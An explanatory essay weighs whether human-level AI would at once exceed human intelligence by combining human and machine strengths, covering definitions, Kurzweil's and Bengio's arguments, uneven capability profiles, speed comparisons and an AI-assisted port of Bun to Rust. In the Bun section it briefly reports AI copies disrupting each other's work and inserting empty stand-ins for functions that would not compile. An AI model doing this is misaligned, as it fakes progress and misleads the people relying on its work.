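# Would human-level AI exceed human intelligence by combining human and machine strengths?

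## The claim and the terms it uses

Human-level AI means an artificial intelligence that does roughly as well as a person across most or all kinds of cognitive work, from planning a journey to learning a new trade from books. Several writers argue that any such AI would surpass people from the start, because it would match them at other kinds of thinking while keeping the advantages computers already have, which are calculating faster, storing more, and copying their contents without error. Others doubt this because the AI might be unable to use those strengths in its own thinking, might lose something by having them, or might do no better than a person using a good computer.

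If the claim is true, there is no period in which AI is merely as capable as people, so employers, schools and governments have no time to adapt to machines of ordinary human ability before they meet something stronger. A slow scenario in *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for general readers, shows why this time matters. In that scenario, AI becomes superintelligent only around 2190, and planning for it today has little point because the people of 2070 will have far better resources for the job. Even if the claim is true, people can still get some warning from living with existing systems that are far better than people at some abilities and worse at others.

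### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Both terms compare a machine with people but leave open which people and which tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), specifies both. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at the level of the median individual on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, is not an ASI because it does only one thing.

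The second bar is very high. Genewein and colleagues illustrate it by imagining tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better than this group, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because with unlimited technology they could first build a superintelligence and then give it the problem.

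"Exceeds human intelligence" can mean that an AI beats an ordinary person, the best person at each task, or the combined efforts of a large organisation. An AI might do the first on the day it appeared and remain a long way from the last. Genewein and colleagues place a system that works at expert level across many tasks, but no higher, somewhere in the wide gap between the median individual and an entire research field. The word "superhuman" is just as inexact, since a pocket calculator is superhuman at long division. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio applies it to an AI that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks. This report always uses the word with a specified task or range of tasks.

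Genewein and colleagues picture AGI and ASI as two regions on one continuous scale. They borrow the scale from the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over all the tasks that a computer could in principle set, with simpler tasks counting for more. They use the score to make the idea of "more intelligent in general" definite rather than applying it literally, and the human level has no special place on it. Because the score is an average, it can hide uneven abilities. They grant that a real system's abilities may be jagged compared with a person's, and they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, because current models are superhuman in many respects and lack only generality.

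The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, divided the higher region by the way in which a mind might be better. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the relevant chapter for a reading group, gives his three forms:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best at tasks that they can split up and complete in parallel.
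- A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people do things that other animals cannot.

The machine strengths (speed, memory, exact copying and the direct sharing of what a system has learned) would contribute more to some of these forms than to others. Faster hardware would turn a human-level AI into a speed superintelligence, and enough copies of it might make a collective one. It is much less obvious that any amount of speed or copying would produce quality superintelligence. Bostrom answers that each form could eventually bring about the others, so in the long run all of them could accomplish the same things. That may be right, but it doesn't show that a human-level AI would have every form at once.

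### Kurzweil's statements of the claim

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has been making the claim since at least 1990. In the postscript to *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Kurzweil (1990) observed that computers then worked tirelessly and kept track of billions of facts, while people were poor at mastering facts but still excelled at turning information into knowledge. He predicted that by the time computers caught up in the areas where people were stronger, they would be even further ahead in the areas where they already led.

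Kurzweil's best example is reading. He saw no reason why a computer that can understand what it reads should not read everything ever written. He cited the mathematician Norbert Wiener's remark that nobody has had a complete mastery of human knowledge for a couple of centuries. A machine with that mastery and only human-level intelligence would have intellectual skills that no person has. This example is more persuasive than a comparison of hardware alone because it shows how human and machine strengths could multiply each other. A computer that understood text could use its speed to learn from far more of it than any person could read.

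He expected computers to reach human levels gradually, with no clear signal when they did. In this debate, "at once" therefore refers to the claim that AI will exceed human intelligence as soon as it matches it, however slowly it reaches that level.

Fifteen years later, in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) presented the same idea as a list, which the researcher Kaj Sotala and others have since lengthened. He wrote that humans can recognize patterns, infer principles from experience and language, and run "what if" experiments in their heads. Machines can recall billions of facts precisely, repeat a skill endlessly once they have mastered it, and share knowledge very quickly. He added that electronic signals travel at close to 300 million metres per second, about three million times as fast as signals in the nerves of mammals, which travel at about 100 metres per second. This ratio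 compares signal speeds and doesn't show how much faster a machine would think. He expected computers to pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s, and from then on to combine the strengths of humans and machines.

The boldest wording is in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), where Kurzweil wrote that computers which reach a level comparable to that of humans "will necessarily soar past it". His example is learning French. A person who learns it cannot transfer that knowledge to a friend, because it consists of intricate patterns of connections among brain cells, which nobody can download. A machine could immediately share what it had learned with billions of others. The example is good, but it concerns a single strength, and it assumes that an AI which learned French as well as a person would hold its knowledge in a form that other machines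 could load. "Necessarily" therefore seems too strong. AI could also soar past the human level without immediately becoming superintelligent. According to the publisher's description of Kurzweil's later book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, AI will exceed human levels by the end of the 2020s but will not vastly outstrip people by almost every measure until the 2030s.

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio (2023) reached the same conclusion from a slightly different starting point. He hypothesized that a computer with human-level *learning abilities* would generally surpass human intelligence because of its additional technological advantages. It could copy itself onto many computers and pool the experience of all the copies, and it could take in the whole internet, which no human could read. Kurzweil's computer first matches human performance and then adds machine strengths, whereas Bengio's matches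 the human ability to learn and can study far more than anyone has time for, so its performance need never pause at the human level. Bengio also wrote "likely" where Kurzweil wrote "necessarily", and he noted that current AI lacks some of the useful built-in learning tendencies that evolution has given brains, so by his own account it did not yet have all the human strengths in the combination.

### The combination argument

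None of these writers set the reasoning out in steps. Put in that form, and under the name of the combination argument, it runs as follows:

1. A human-level AI matches people at every kind of cognitive work.
2. Machines exceed people in speed, memory and copying.
3. A human-level AI would keep these strengths and could apply them to human kinds of thinking.
4. To match people at everything and exceed them at something important is to exceed human intelligence.

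Therefore a human-level AI exceeds human intelligence as soon as it exists.

A critic of premise 1 denies that an AI must match people at *every* kind of work to count as human-level, or that any real system will ever have such even abilities. A critic of premise 2 argues that the advantages are smaller than the lists suggest when whole minds are compared instead of components. A critic of premise 3 argues that a machine that thinks as people do would not keep the strengths of ordinary computers, or would not benefit from them. A critic of premise 4 argues that the extra strengths do not amount to greater intelligence, since a person with a computer has much the same strengths.

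Premise 1 is stricter than the definition that Genewein and colleagues use. Their AGI reaches the median on *most* cognitive tasks, and a system can do that while failing badly at the rest. The difference matters because of premise 4, which has a simple mathematical core. Suppose that a person scores $h_i$ on task $i$ and the AI scores $a_i$. If $a_i \geq h_i$ for every task, and $a_j > h_j$ for at least one, then

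$$\sum_i w_i a_i > \sum_i w_i h_i$$

for any positive weights $w_i$. It makes no difference how anyone ranks the tasks by importance: the AI comes out ahead. Allow a single task on which the AI falls short, however, and the guarantee is gone, because the verdict now depends on how much weight that task deserves. The inequality is also silent about the size of the lead. If the AI is better only at task $j$, the lead is $w_j(a_j - h_j)$, which is tiny when the task hardly matters. Hence the word "important" in premise 4.

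Premise 2 is probably the easiest of the four to accept. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems: faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger memory, the ability to move between computers, exact replication, and the sharing of experience at high bandwidth. All six grow as computers improve. Brains use very little power, although premise 2 is not about energy use. Bengio puts a human brain at about 12 watts and a cluster of 10,000 AI chips, of the sort that trained the leading models of 2023, at around a million watts. This compares one brain with the machinery for creating a model, so it is weak evidence of how much power a model needs to run.

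The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is that the AI would both *keep* the strengths and be able to *apply* them. An AI could keep them without being able to apply them. For example, it may run on a chip that performs billions of exact multiplications a second and still be unable to multiply two long numbers reliably in its own reasoning. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated along these lines in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. As Kurzweil reported the idea in 1990, a machine with actual intelligence might be bad at fast, accurate arithmetic because the concepts it associated with the numbers would distract it. Kurzweil called this dubious but gave no reason.

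While Hofstadter suggests that human-like thought might deprive an AI of its machine strengths, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence worries that those strengths might keep an AI from developing some human-like thought. According to Genewein and colleagues, Lawrence argues that people have to form deep models of the world and of one another because they can take in and give out information only slowly relative to how much they process internally. A machine without this bottleneck may never need such models and so may never acquire them. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data does seem to give AI systems at least some grasp of human abstractions, but they leave open whether that is enough.

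### The argument from recursive improvement

A separate argument reaches a similar conclusion. AI research is cognitive work, so a human-level AI could do it about as well as human researchers. Its research would help produce a better AI, the better AI would do better research, and so on. The mathematician I. J. Good was describing this loop, known as recursive improvement, when he wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. If the loop continues, AI passes the human level even if the first system to reach it had no advantage over people.

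This argument does not depend on premise 3, because it applies even to an AI with no machine strengths, one that thinks at a person's pace, forgets as a person does and cannot be copied. Under the combination argument, such an AI has no lead over people. But it can still work in a laboratory, and if the laboratory designs a better AI, that successor is above the human level and can take over the work. A newly hired human colleague could also contribute, but the research would improve the AI's kind and leave the colleague's brain unchanged. The argument does depend on one part of premise 1, that the AI matches people at AI research. It also adds the assumption that better researchers can keep finding improvements even as the improvements get harder to find.

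Without the machine strengths, though, the loop might run very slowly, since one more researcher of ordinary ability adds little to a field of thousands. This is presumably why the two arguments so often appear together. In 2005, for example, Kurzweil described machines redesigning themselves by doing engineering as humans do, "only at far higher speeds and capacities". Those advantages, which come from the combination argument, affect how fast the loop runs, but whether it leads past the human level depends on whether the research keeps producing improvements.

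The two arguments also differ on how long AI would stay at the human level. *Plenty of Room Above Us* quotes the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who suggested that the best answer to whether computers will ever be as smart as humans is probably "Yes, but only briefly." Recursive improvement allows for a brief period at the human level, because research takes time and somebody has to build the successor. The combination argument implies no such period. If premise 3 is false but AI research keeps succeeding, AI will be about as capable as people for as long as it takes human-level researchers, human or artificial, to build something better than themselves.

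## What "human level" has to mean

Premise 1 of the combination argument requires an AI that matches people at every kind of cognitive work. Many writers who speak of human-level AI mean something weaker, and how much the argument proves depends on which of three readings they have in mind:

- Every-task reading: the AI is at least as good as people at every task, so its weakest ability sets the date.
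- Average reading: the AI's abilities average out at the human level, so strengths can make up for weaknesses.
- Paid-work reading: the AI can do a person's work for what a person costs.

If "human level" means at least as good as people at every task, human-level AI would exceed human intelligence almost by definition. It would be no better than people only if all its abilities exactly equaled theirs, and there is no reason why skills as different as translation, geometry and tact should reach that point at the same time. An AI that is ahead in one skill and behind in none is ahead overall, though perhaps only slightly. Whether anyone will ever build such an AI remains an open question.

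Some definitions include machine strengths from the start. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes "full" AGI as the most capable people combined into one worker, who also speaks 100 languages, has an exceptional memory, works fast, never tires and costs less than the minimum wage. This worker obviously surpasses people, but a definition can't show that the first AI to deserve the name "human-level" will be like this.

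AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) sets an easier standard. It defines superhuman AI as a set of systems that together reach the human level across virtually all tasks and substantially surpass it on some. An AI that met the every-task reading would count as superhuman if it also substantially surpassed humans on a few tasks. But the definition also covers a collection of separate programs, such as one for chess and another for translation, while the combination argument is about a single AI with both human and machine strengths.

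The other two readings leave the claim open because they already include the machine strengths. An AI might take a day to write a report that would also take a person a day, but read all the sources in a minute and spend the remaining hours correcting errors of judgement that no person would have made. It keeps up with the person partly because it reads so fast, so concluding from its reading speed that it must be superhuman at writing reports counts that speed twice. The same applies to an AI that reaches the human average only because a vast store of facts makes up for poor planning.

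The paid-work reading of "human level" goes back at least to 2005. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes Nils Nilsson, who wrote that year that systems with true human-level intelligence should be able to perform the tasks for which people get paid. OpenAI's charter sets a higher standard, systems that *outperform* people at most economically valuable work, so an AI that met it would exceed people at that work by definition. An AI that only just met Nilsson's standard probably wouldn't stay at that level for long. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so an AI that costs as much as a person today would cost at most a quarter as much in a year. The lower cost wouldn't in itself make the AI more intelligent, but the savings could pay for more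 copies or longer thinking.

### Six abilities that double every year

A small example shows how far apart the readings can be. Suppose that an AI has six abilities, which stand at 8, 4, 2, 1, 1/2 and 1/4 times the human level, and that each of them doubles every year. Since these levels are ratios, the natural average is the geometric mean, which multiplies the six numbers and takes the sixth root:

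$$\left(8 \cdot 4 \cdot 2 \cdot 1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/6} = 8^{1/6} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$$

On the average reading, this AI reached human level six months ago and has since passed it. On the every-task reading, it needs two more years, because its weakest ability must double twice, from 1/4 to 1. Over the same two years, its strongest ability grows from 8 to 32. So when the AI first matches people at every task, it is level with them at one ability and between 2 and 32 times better at the other five.

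The numbers are invented, and "eight times the human level" has a clearer meaning for reading speed than for tact. The assumption of equal growth also does a lot of the work. In general, an ability that stands at a fraction $w$ of the human level and doubles every $d$ years needs

$$d \, \log_2 \frac{1}{w}$$

years to catch up. If the weakest ability doubled only every four years, it would take eight years, by which time the strongest, still doubling yearly, would be at 2,048. If the weakest never improved, the AI would never be human-level on the every-task reading, even though its average would go on rising.

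The lead could also be much smaller than 32 if developers concentrate on the weaknesses. If the two abilities below the human level doubled every three months, both would catch up within six months, when the strongest ability would be at about 11. Some abilities also have a ceiling. As AI Impacts point out, people already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and no intellect can get much more value than a person from choosing lunch from a menu. The AI would have no lead only if every strength stopped at the human level, or fell back to it, while the weaknesses caught up.

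### When a job needs every ability

Most jobs draw on several abilities, and then a weak one can hold down the whole output. Treat the six levels as speeds, and take a job with six steps that each take a person an hour and each rely on a different ability. The AI needs

$$\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2} + 1 + 2 + 4 = 7.875 \text{ hours}$$

against the person's six. It works at 76% of human speed, even though its average ability is 1.4 times the human level. More speed in the strong abilities hardly helps. If the four best steps took no time at all, the two slow ones would still take six hours, exactly as long as the person needs for the entire job.

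With every ability doubling yearly, the AI would draw level on this job in about five months. If an hour of its time also cost the same as an hour of the person's, that would be the date on which it met the paid-work reading for this job. The three readings therefore pick out three different machines:

| Reading | When the AI meets it | Weakest ability then | Strongest ability then |
|---|---|---|---|
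| Average | six months ago | 0.18 | 5.7 |
| Paid work (the six-step job) | in about five months | 0.33 | 10.5 |
| Every task | in two years | 1 | 32 |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a formula that connects these cases. For $n$ abilities with scores $s_i$, the generalised mean is

$$M_p = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p} \right)^{1/p}$$

and the exponent $p$ determines how far a strength can make up for a weakness. At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. At $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, which gives the speed on the six-step job. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, only the weakest ability counts, as on the every-task reading. A disagreement about whether some AI is human-level may therefore be a disagreement about $p$, between people who agree on every one of its scores.

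The right value of $p$ depends on the work. If an AI does one step slowly, the job takes longer, but if it can't do the step at all, the job doesn't get finished unless a person takes over that step or the AI finds a way around it. Such workarounds are fairly common. For example, chess programs beat grandmasters by searching a huge number of positions, even if they lack a feel for the game.

### How uneven current systems are

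The best-known attempt to measure a whole profile is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as broad and skilled as a well-educated adult's. To make this testable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists have built from more than a century of test results. The framework gives each of ten broad abilities ten points out of 100 and divides those points among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for working out what other people know, one for planning and one for inferring an unstated rule from feedback. A grader sets tasks for each skill and judges whether the AI can do them.

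| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Scores improved very unevenly between the two models. Mathematics rose from 4 to full marks, while long-term memory storage stayed at zero because neither model could retain what it learned from one session to the next. Both models scored only three points for speed, which is surprising because speed heads most lists of machine strengths. They earned those points by reading, writing and doing simple sums quickly, and got nothing for the other seven skills, which include reaction time and moving a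 pointer.

These scores measure an AI's shortfalls but not how far it exceeds the human standard. An AI gets ten points for mathematics when it matches a proficient adult, and no more if it surpasses every mathematician alive. Hendrycks and colleagues describe current AI as narrower than well-educated people overall but far smarter on some specific tasks. The cap is useful because extra ability in one area can't make up for a shortfall in another, so a score of 100% comes close to meeting the every-task reading for the abilities in the test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the theory fixes the ten abilities in advance, so nobody can get a system to pass by choosing only the abilities at which it excels. But an AI could score 100% by just matching proficient adults or by far surpassing them, so the score would not settle whether it was superhuman at anything.

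Below 100%, the total is hard to interpret. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain new information could be generally intelligent, however well it scored elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, and warn that an AI could score 90% while having a form of amnesia. Fourati applied the generalised mean to their scores for GPT-5 and got an ordinary average of 58 (they report 57), a geometric mean of 16 and a harmonic mean of 0. The 16 deserves little trust. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number, and a different tiny number would have given a different score. He also simulated a successor that improved only in memory storage, to 30%. This raised the ordinary average by three points but lifted the geometric mean above 50.

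An AI can sometimes hide such a weakness by using a strength to compensate. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", such as using a huge context window in place of lasting memory or a search tool in place of accurate recall. They consider the resulting appearance of generality brittle, and expect the context-window method to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. On the paid-work reading, though, a contortion is as good as the ability it replaces if it gets the job done at an acceptable price.

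GPT-5 is no longer a current model, but newer research also finds uneven profiles. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, profiled six AI systems on 18 capabilities. They had a language model rate existing test questions from 0 to 5 on how much of each capability they demand, then inferred each system's level from the point at which its answers start to fail. Differences between capabilities were larger than differences between model families, so the unevenness doesn't seem specific to one developer. Drawing on earlier studies, they add that large language models hold far more factual knowledge than any one person, but that the ability to see and act reliably in cluttered, realistic surroundings remains fragile. The comparison with people is loose, because the researchers set the levels by their own judgment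 of how many adults would manage each one and have not yet profiled any human workers.

On the tasks they do best, current systems far exceed ordinary people. Genewein and colleagues list hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch of AI runs, and the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Such results support their expectation that the first human-level AI will already be superhuman at many tasks, provided that developers can add the missing abilities without losing existing strengths. But their definition requires only median human performance on most tasks, so an AI could meet it and still fail premise 1.

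Nobody could currently confirm that an AI had met premise 1. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework with its own list of ten faculties, finds large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) has a similar list, which adds cognitive flexibility and emotional intelligence, and suggests that the abilities missing from tests are also scarce in training data. If so, those abilities are more likely than others to be weak, and an AI could look human-level on every existing test well before it was.

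### Which people set the standard

"As good as people" might mean as good as the median person or the best person at each task. On a common scale, summarised in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), an AI is competent at a task when it outperforms more than 50% of people, expert above 90%, virtuoso above 99%, and superhuman when it outperforms everyone.

If the standard is the best person at each task, no human being meets it. AI Impacts points out that no single brain matches every other brain on every task. An AI that did would surpass every individual even if it had no machine strengths, because nobody is at once a leading surgeon, a leading composer and a leading tax lawyer. Premise 1 would then establish the conclusion for individuals without premises 2 and 3, but it would be much harder to satisfy. Human experts show that each of these skills is possible in some brain,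 but not that one system can have all of them for the cost of one brain. If a brain had room for only one career, an AI able to do any career would have to store far more, and might cost more to run. AI Impacts replies that the right comparison is with the labour of the one person who does the task, since an expensive system can spread its cost over many tasks.

The median is a more modest standard, but being above it on every faculty is also less ordinary than it sounds. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing an AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school and who get the same tools as the AI. One profile they describe is above the sample's median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would have such a profile. People who do well at one kind of thinking tend to do well at others, so the true share must be larger,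 but many people above the median overall will fall below it on at least one faculty. An AI with this profile would be unusually well-rounded by human standards, but about half of the sample would still do better on any faculty where it was only just above the median. Whether it exceeds human intelligence depends on how much being well-rounded is worth, and Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out how much a weakness in one faculty matters in real work.

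### The objection that people are not general either

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, deny that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. They argue that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and that people feel general only because they can't perceive what they are missing. By their account, even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is poor at chess compared with an easily written program. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk answer that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

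Both sides may be right, since one describes a brain with unlimited resources and the other describes a real brain. The dispute doesn't affect premise 1, which compares the AI with people only on kinds of work that people do, whether or not that range counts as "general". If anything, including tasks that people can't do at all would favour the machine.

The paper poses a stronger challenge to the combination argument when it turns to what developers will build. It argues that because resources are finite, a system that concentrates on a narrow task will usually outdo one that spreads itself over many. Its preferred goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is an AI that can *learn* to exceed people at anything important that they do, and can also fill in gaps where they have no ability. Developers who pursued this goal might never bother to match people at unimportant things. AI could then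 surpass people at medicine, engineering and law without ever reaching human level on the every-task reading, which the combination argument takes as its starting point. It is unclear how likely this is. The human brain is also finite, yet it covers the whole human range, so limited resources don't rule out such breadth, and many of today's leading systems are broad language models.

Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, draws a sharper line between human-level AI and AGI. He imagines a company that announces a human-level AI which can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number, and explains that most people can't either. This AI is human-level in the sense of being *no better* than people, so the combination argument fails for it because it lacks the machine strengths that the argument relies on. But someone would have to deliberately limit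 a computer's abilities to produce such an AI. The example mainly shows that "matches people" in premise 1 has to mean "is at least as good as people".

Yampolskiy defines AGI as an agent that can learn anything that any other agent can learn. People don't meet this definition. He cites LeCun's thought experiment in which a device shuffles the million fibres of the optic nerve into a fixed random order, after which the brain would never learn to see as well as before, even if the change came in infancy. Since an AGI in his sense can do everything that a superintelligence can, he treats them as equal and writes human-level AI ≤ AGI = superintelligence. He concludes that the debate about how fast superintelligence will follow AGI "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions", where a hard takeoff is a very rapid jump to superintelligence. This conclusion follows from raising the standard for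 AGI to superintelligence, so it doesn't show how soon a machine at the human level would go beyond it.

He also argues that, over all possible problems, an agent that integrated the skills of the programs of 2020 would already outperform any individual, because there are so many problems that people can't even attempt. On the average reading, with a list of tasks this long, AI might have exceeded human intelligence years ago, while still being unable to hold down an ordinary job.

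*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) responds to the confusion by abandoning a single threshold. It argues that abilities will not emerge simultaneously, so there is no clear point at which AI reaches human level. It recommends watching for three dangerous abilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research and development. The argument from recursive improvement needs only the last of these, and an AI could acquire it while still falling short of premise 1 in every other ability.

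## Speed

According to premise 2 of the combination argument, machines are faster than humans, and the usual evidence is a comparison of their parts. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second (2 GHz), ten million times the rate. Like Kurzweil, he also compared signal speeds, which he put at no more than 120 metres a second for axons, the fibres that link neurons, and at the speed of light for processors.

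Neither ratio measures how fast a mind thinks. A machine would think ten million times as fast as a person only if one processor cycle did the work of one neural signal and the brain sent its signals one at a time. But the brain has around 86 billion neurons working at once. If all of them fired at their peak rate, they would send some 17 trillion signals a second. A processor that did one operation per cycle would do 2 billion operations a second, so by this count the brain would be more than 8,000 times as fast. This figure is no more reliable than the ten-million one, because few neurons fire at their peak rate and an AI chip does a great many operations per cycle.

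*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a more careful estimate. Neurons fire at most a hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times a second. The supplement estimates that even if a machine needed a thousand switchings in sequence to do the work of one neural signal, it would think 10,000 times as fast as a person. However, the thousand steps cover only passing on a signal, and the supplement acknowledges that there is no consensus on how much computation determines whether a neuron fires. The estimate also concerns what physics allows. The first human-level AI will run on whatever hardware its developers can afford, so the total amount of computation matters as well as the speed of each step.

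Estimates of the computing power a mind needs differ enormously. Sotala (2012) collected several in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. Two put it at $10^{11}$ and $10^{14}$ operations a second, while an emulation, which would simulate a particular brain in detail, might need from $10^{18}$ to $10^{25}$. A machine that does $10^{15}$ operations a second could think 10,000 times as fast as a person if the lowest estimate is right, and ten times as fast if the second is right. If the machine ran an emulation, one second of thought would take about 17 minutes at the low end of the range and more than three centuries at the high end.

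The difference in speed between axon signals and light matters more for how large a machine could be than for how fast it could think. A signal moving at 120 metres a second crosses ten centimetres of brain in about 0.8 milliseconds. Light travels about 250 kilometres in that time, so a machine could be far larger than a brain and still send signals between its most distant parts just as quickly.

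### Serial speed and parallel throughput

Serial speed is how quickly a system completes steps that each depend on the one before. Parallel throughput is how much it completes in a given time by doing many things at once. Only serial speed makes a mind faster in the everyday sense. According to Sotala, a mind with twice a brain's serial power might experience two seconds for each of ours, and even a 10% advantage would give it more than an extra month each year.

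Extra processors help less than their number suggests. By Amdahl's law, if processors can share a fraction $f$ of the work, then $n$ of them finish it

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

times as fast as one. With $f$ at 90%, a thousand processors are less than ten times as fast as one, because the remaining tenth still runs step by step. The computer scientist John Gustafson replied that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems, and that the parts of a problem that grow are mostly the parts that processors can share. Sotala accordingly expects extra parallel power to act like a larger working memory. The mind could follow more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in a decision, though it might not reach the decision any sooner.

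### How fast current models read and write

A language model, the kind of neural network at the core of today's general AI systems, handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It can process all the tokens of a document in parallel, but it has to produce its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on those already written.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, measured how quickly models read by sending them long passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. It told them to reply at once with the single word "OK" and timed the wait. For 850,000 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol took about 15 seconds and its GPT-6 Sol about 17. Based on fitted curves, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 would take about 20 seconds and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 27. By the common rule of thumb that four tokens make three words, 850,000 tokens is about 640,000 words,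 or six long novels.

The August 2026 version of the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes about 78 tokens a second. The table compares these speeds with round figures for a fluent adult.

| Activity | Person (words a minute) | Model (words a minute) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 250 | 2,500,000 (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 10,000 |
| Writing, against human speech | 150 | 3,500 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 23 |
| Writing, against human typing | 40 | 3,500 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 88 |

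The reading ratio matches the 10,000 in If Anyone Builds It only by coincidence. Epoch AI timed how long models take to process text, and answering "OK" requires no understanding of six novels. A person who spent 42 hours reading the same books would presumably have thought about them. In some models, the advantage also shrinks as the text gets longer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, 10,000 more tokens added 0.14 seconds to the time for a prompt of 100,000 tokens and 0.32 seconds for a prompt of a million. Epoch AI attributes the rise to a design in which the model processes each token in relation to all the earlier ones. For Claude Sonnet 5, the added time stayed at about 0.13 seconds.

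Writing speed doesn't include the time a model works before it begins its answer. LMSpeed, a comparison site, reports that GPT-5.4, a model from early 2026, writes 86 tokens a second but takes 198 seconds to start. Claude Opus 4.6, from the same period, starts after 1.3 seconds and writes 45 tokens a second. On a 300-word answer, GPT-5.4 would average about 90 words a minute, which is slower than speech. A person might also need three minutes to think about a hard question, but a model's lead over a person is still much smaller for whole answers than for writing speed alone.

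### The port of Bun

Long jobs give a fairer comparison, because they include reading, thinking and corrections. The 500,000-line translation that Genewein and colleagues list is one of the best documented. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the project, which moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner used up to 64 copies of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at a time. The new code passed all of Bun's tests after 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

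Most of the 11 days went on making the code work. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the copies wrote the code in about two days, then spent another 12 hours on errors that stopped it from running. Sumner estimates there were about 16,000 of these errors. In the two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and fixing the remaining 23 took several more days.

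By Sumner's figures, the project took 11 days, about 33 times less than the year three engineers would have needed to do it by hand. Much of this gain came from using many copies and running them through the night, as a single copy was nowhere near 33 times as fast as an engineer. Three engineers work about 6,000 hours in a year, whereas 64 copies running nonstop for 11 days would work nearly 17,000, so each would have done less per hour than an engineer. However, 64 was the peak. If the average was about 23, a copy would have done as much per hour as an engineer. In a typical step, one copy wrote, two looked for faults and a fourth made the corrections, so half of the copies were checking.

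The 11-day figure also leaves out a lot of human work. Before the model wrote any code, Sumner spent three hours deciding with it how to translate each pattern. He then monitored the copies for most of the project and rewrote their instructions when things went wrong. Some copies ran commands that disrupted the work of others, and some put empty stand-ins in place of functions that would not compile. The finished code had 19 known faults that the old version did not have, all since fixed. Eight weeks after the merge, it was still available only as a preview.

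Checking the code could easily have cancelled the gain. The port added about a million lines, and a person reading one line a second would need 280 hours, or seven working weeks, to read them all. Sumner read a lot of the code himself but relied mainly on the reviewing copies and on an existing set of tests that made more than a million checks. Few kinds of work have tests like these. If a model drafted a hundred legal contracts in an afternoon, a lawyer would still have to read them at human speed.

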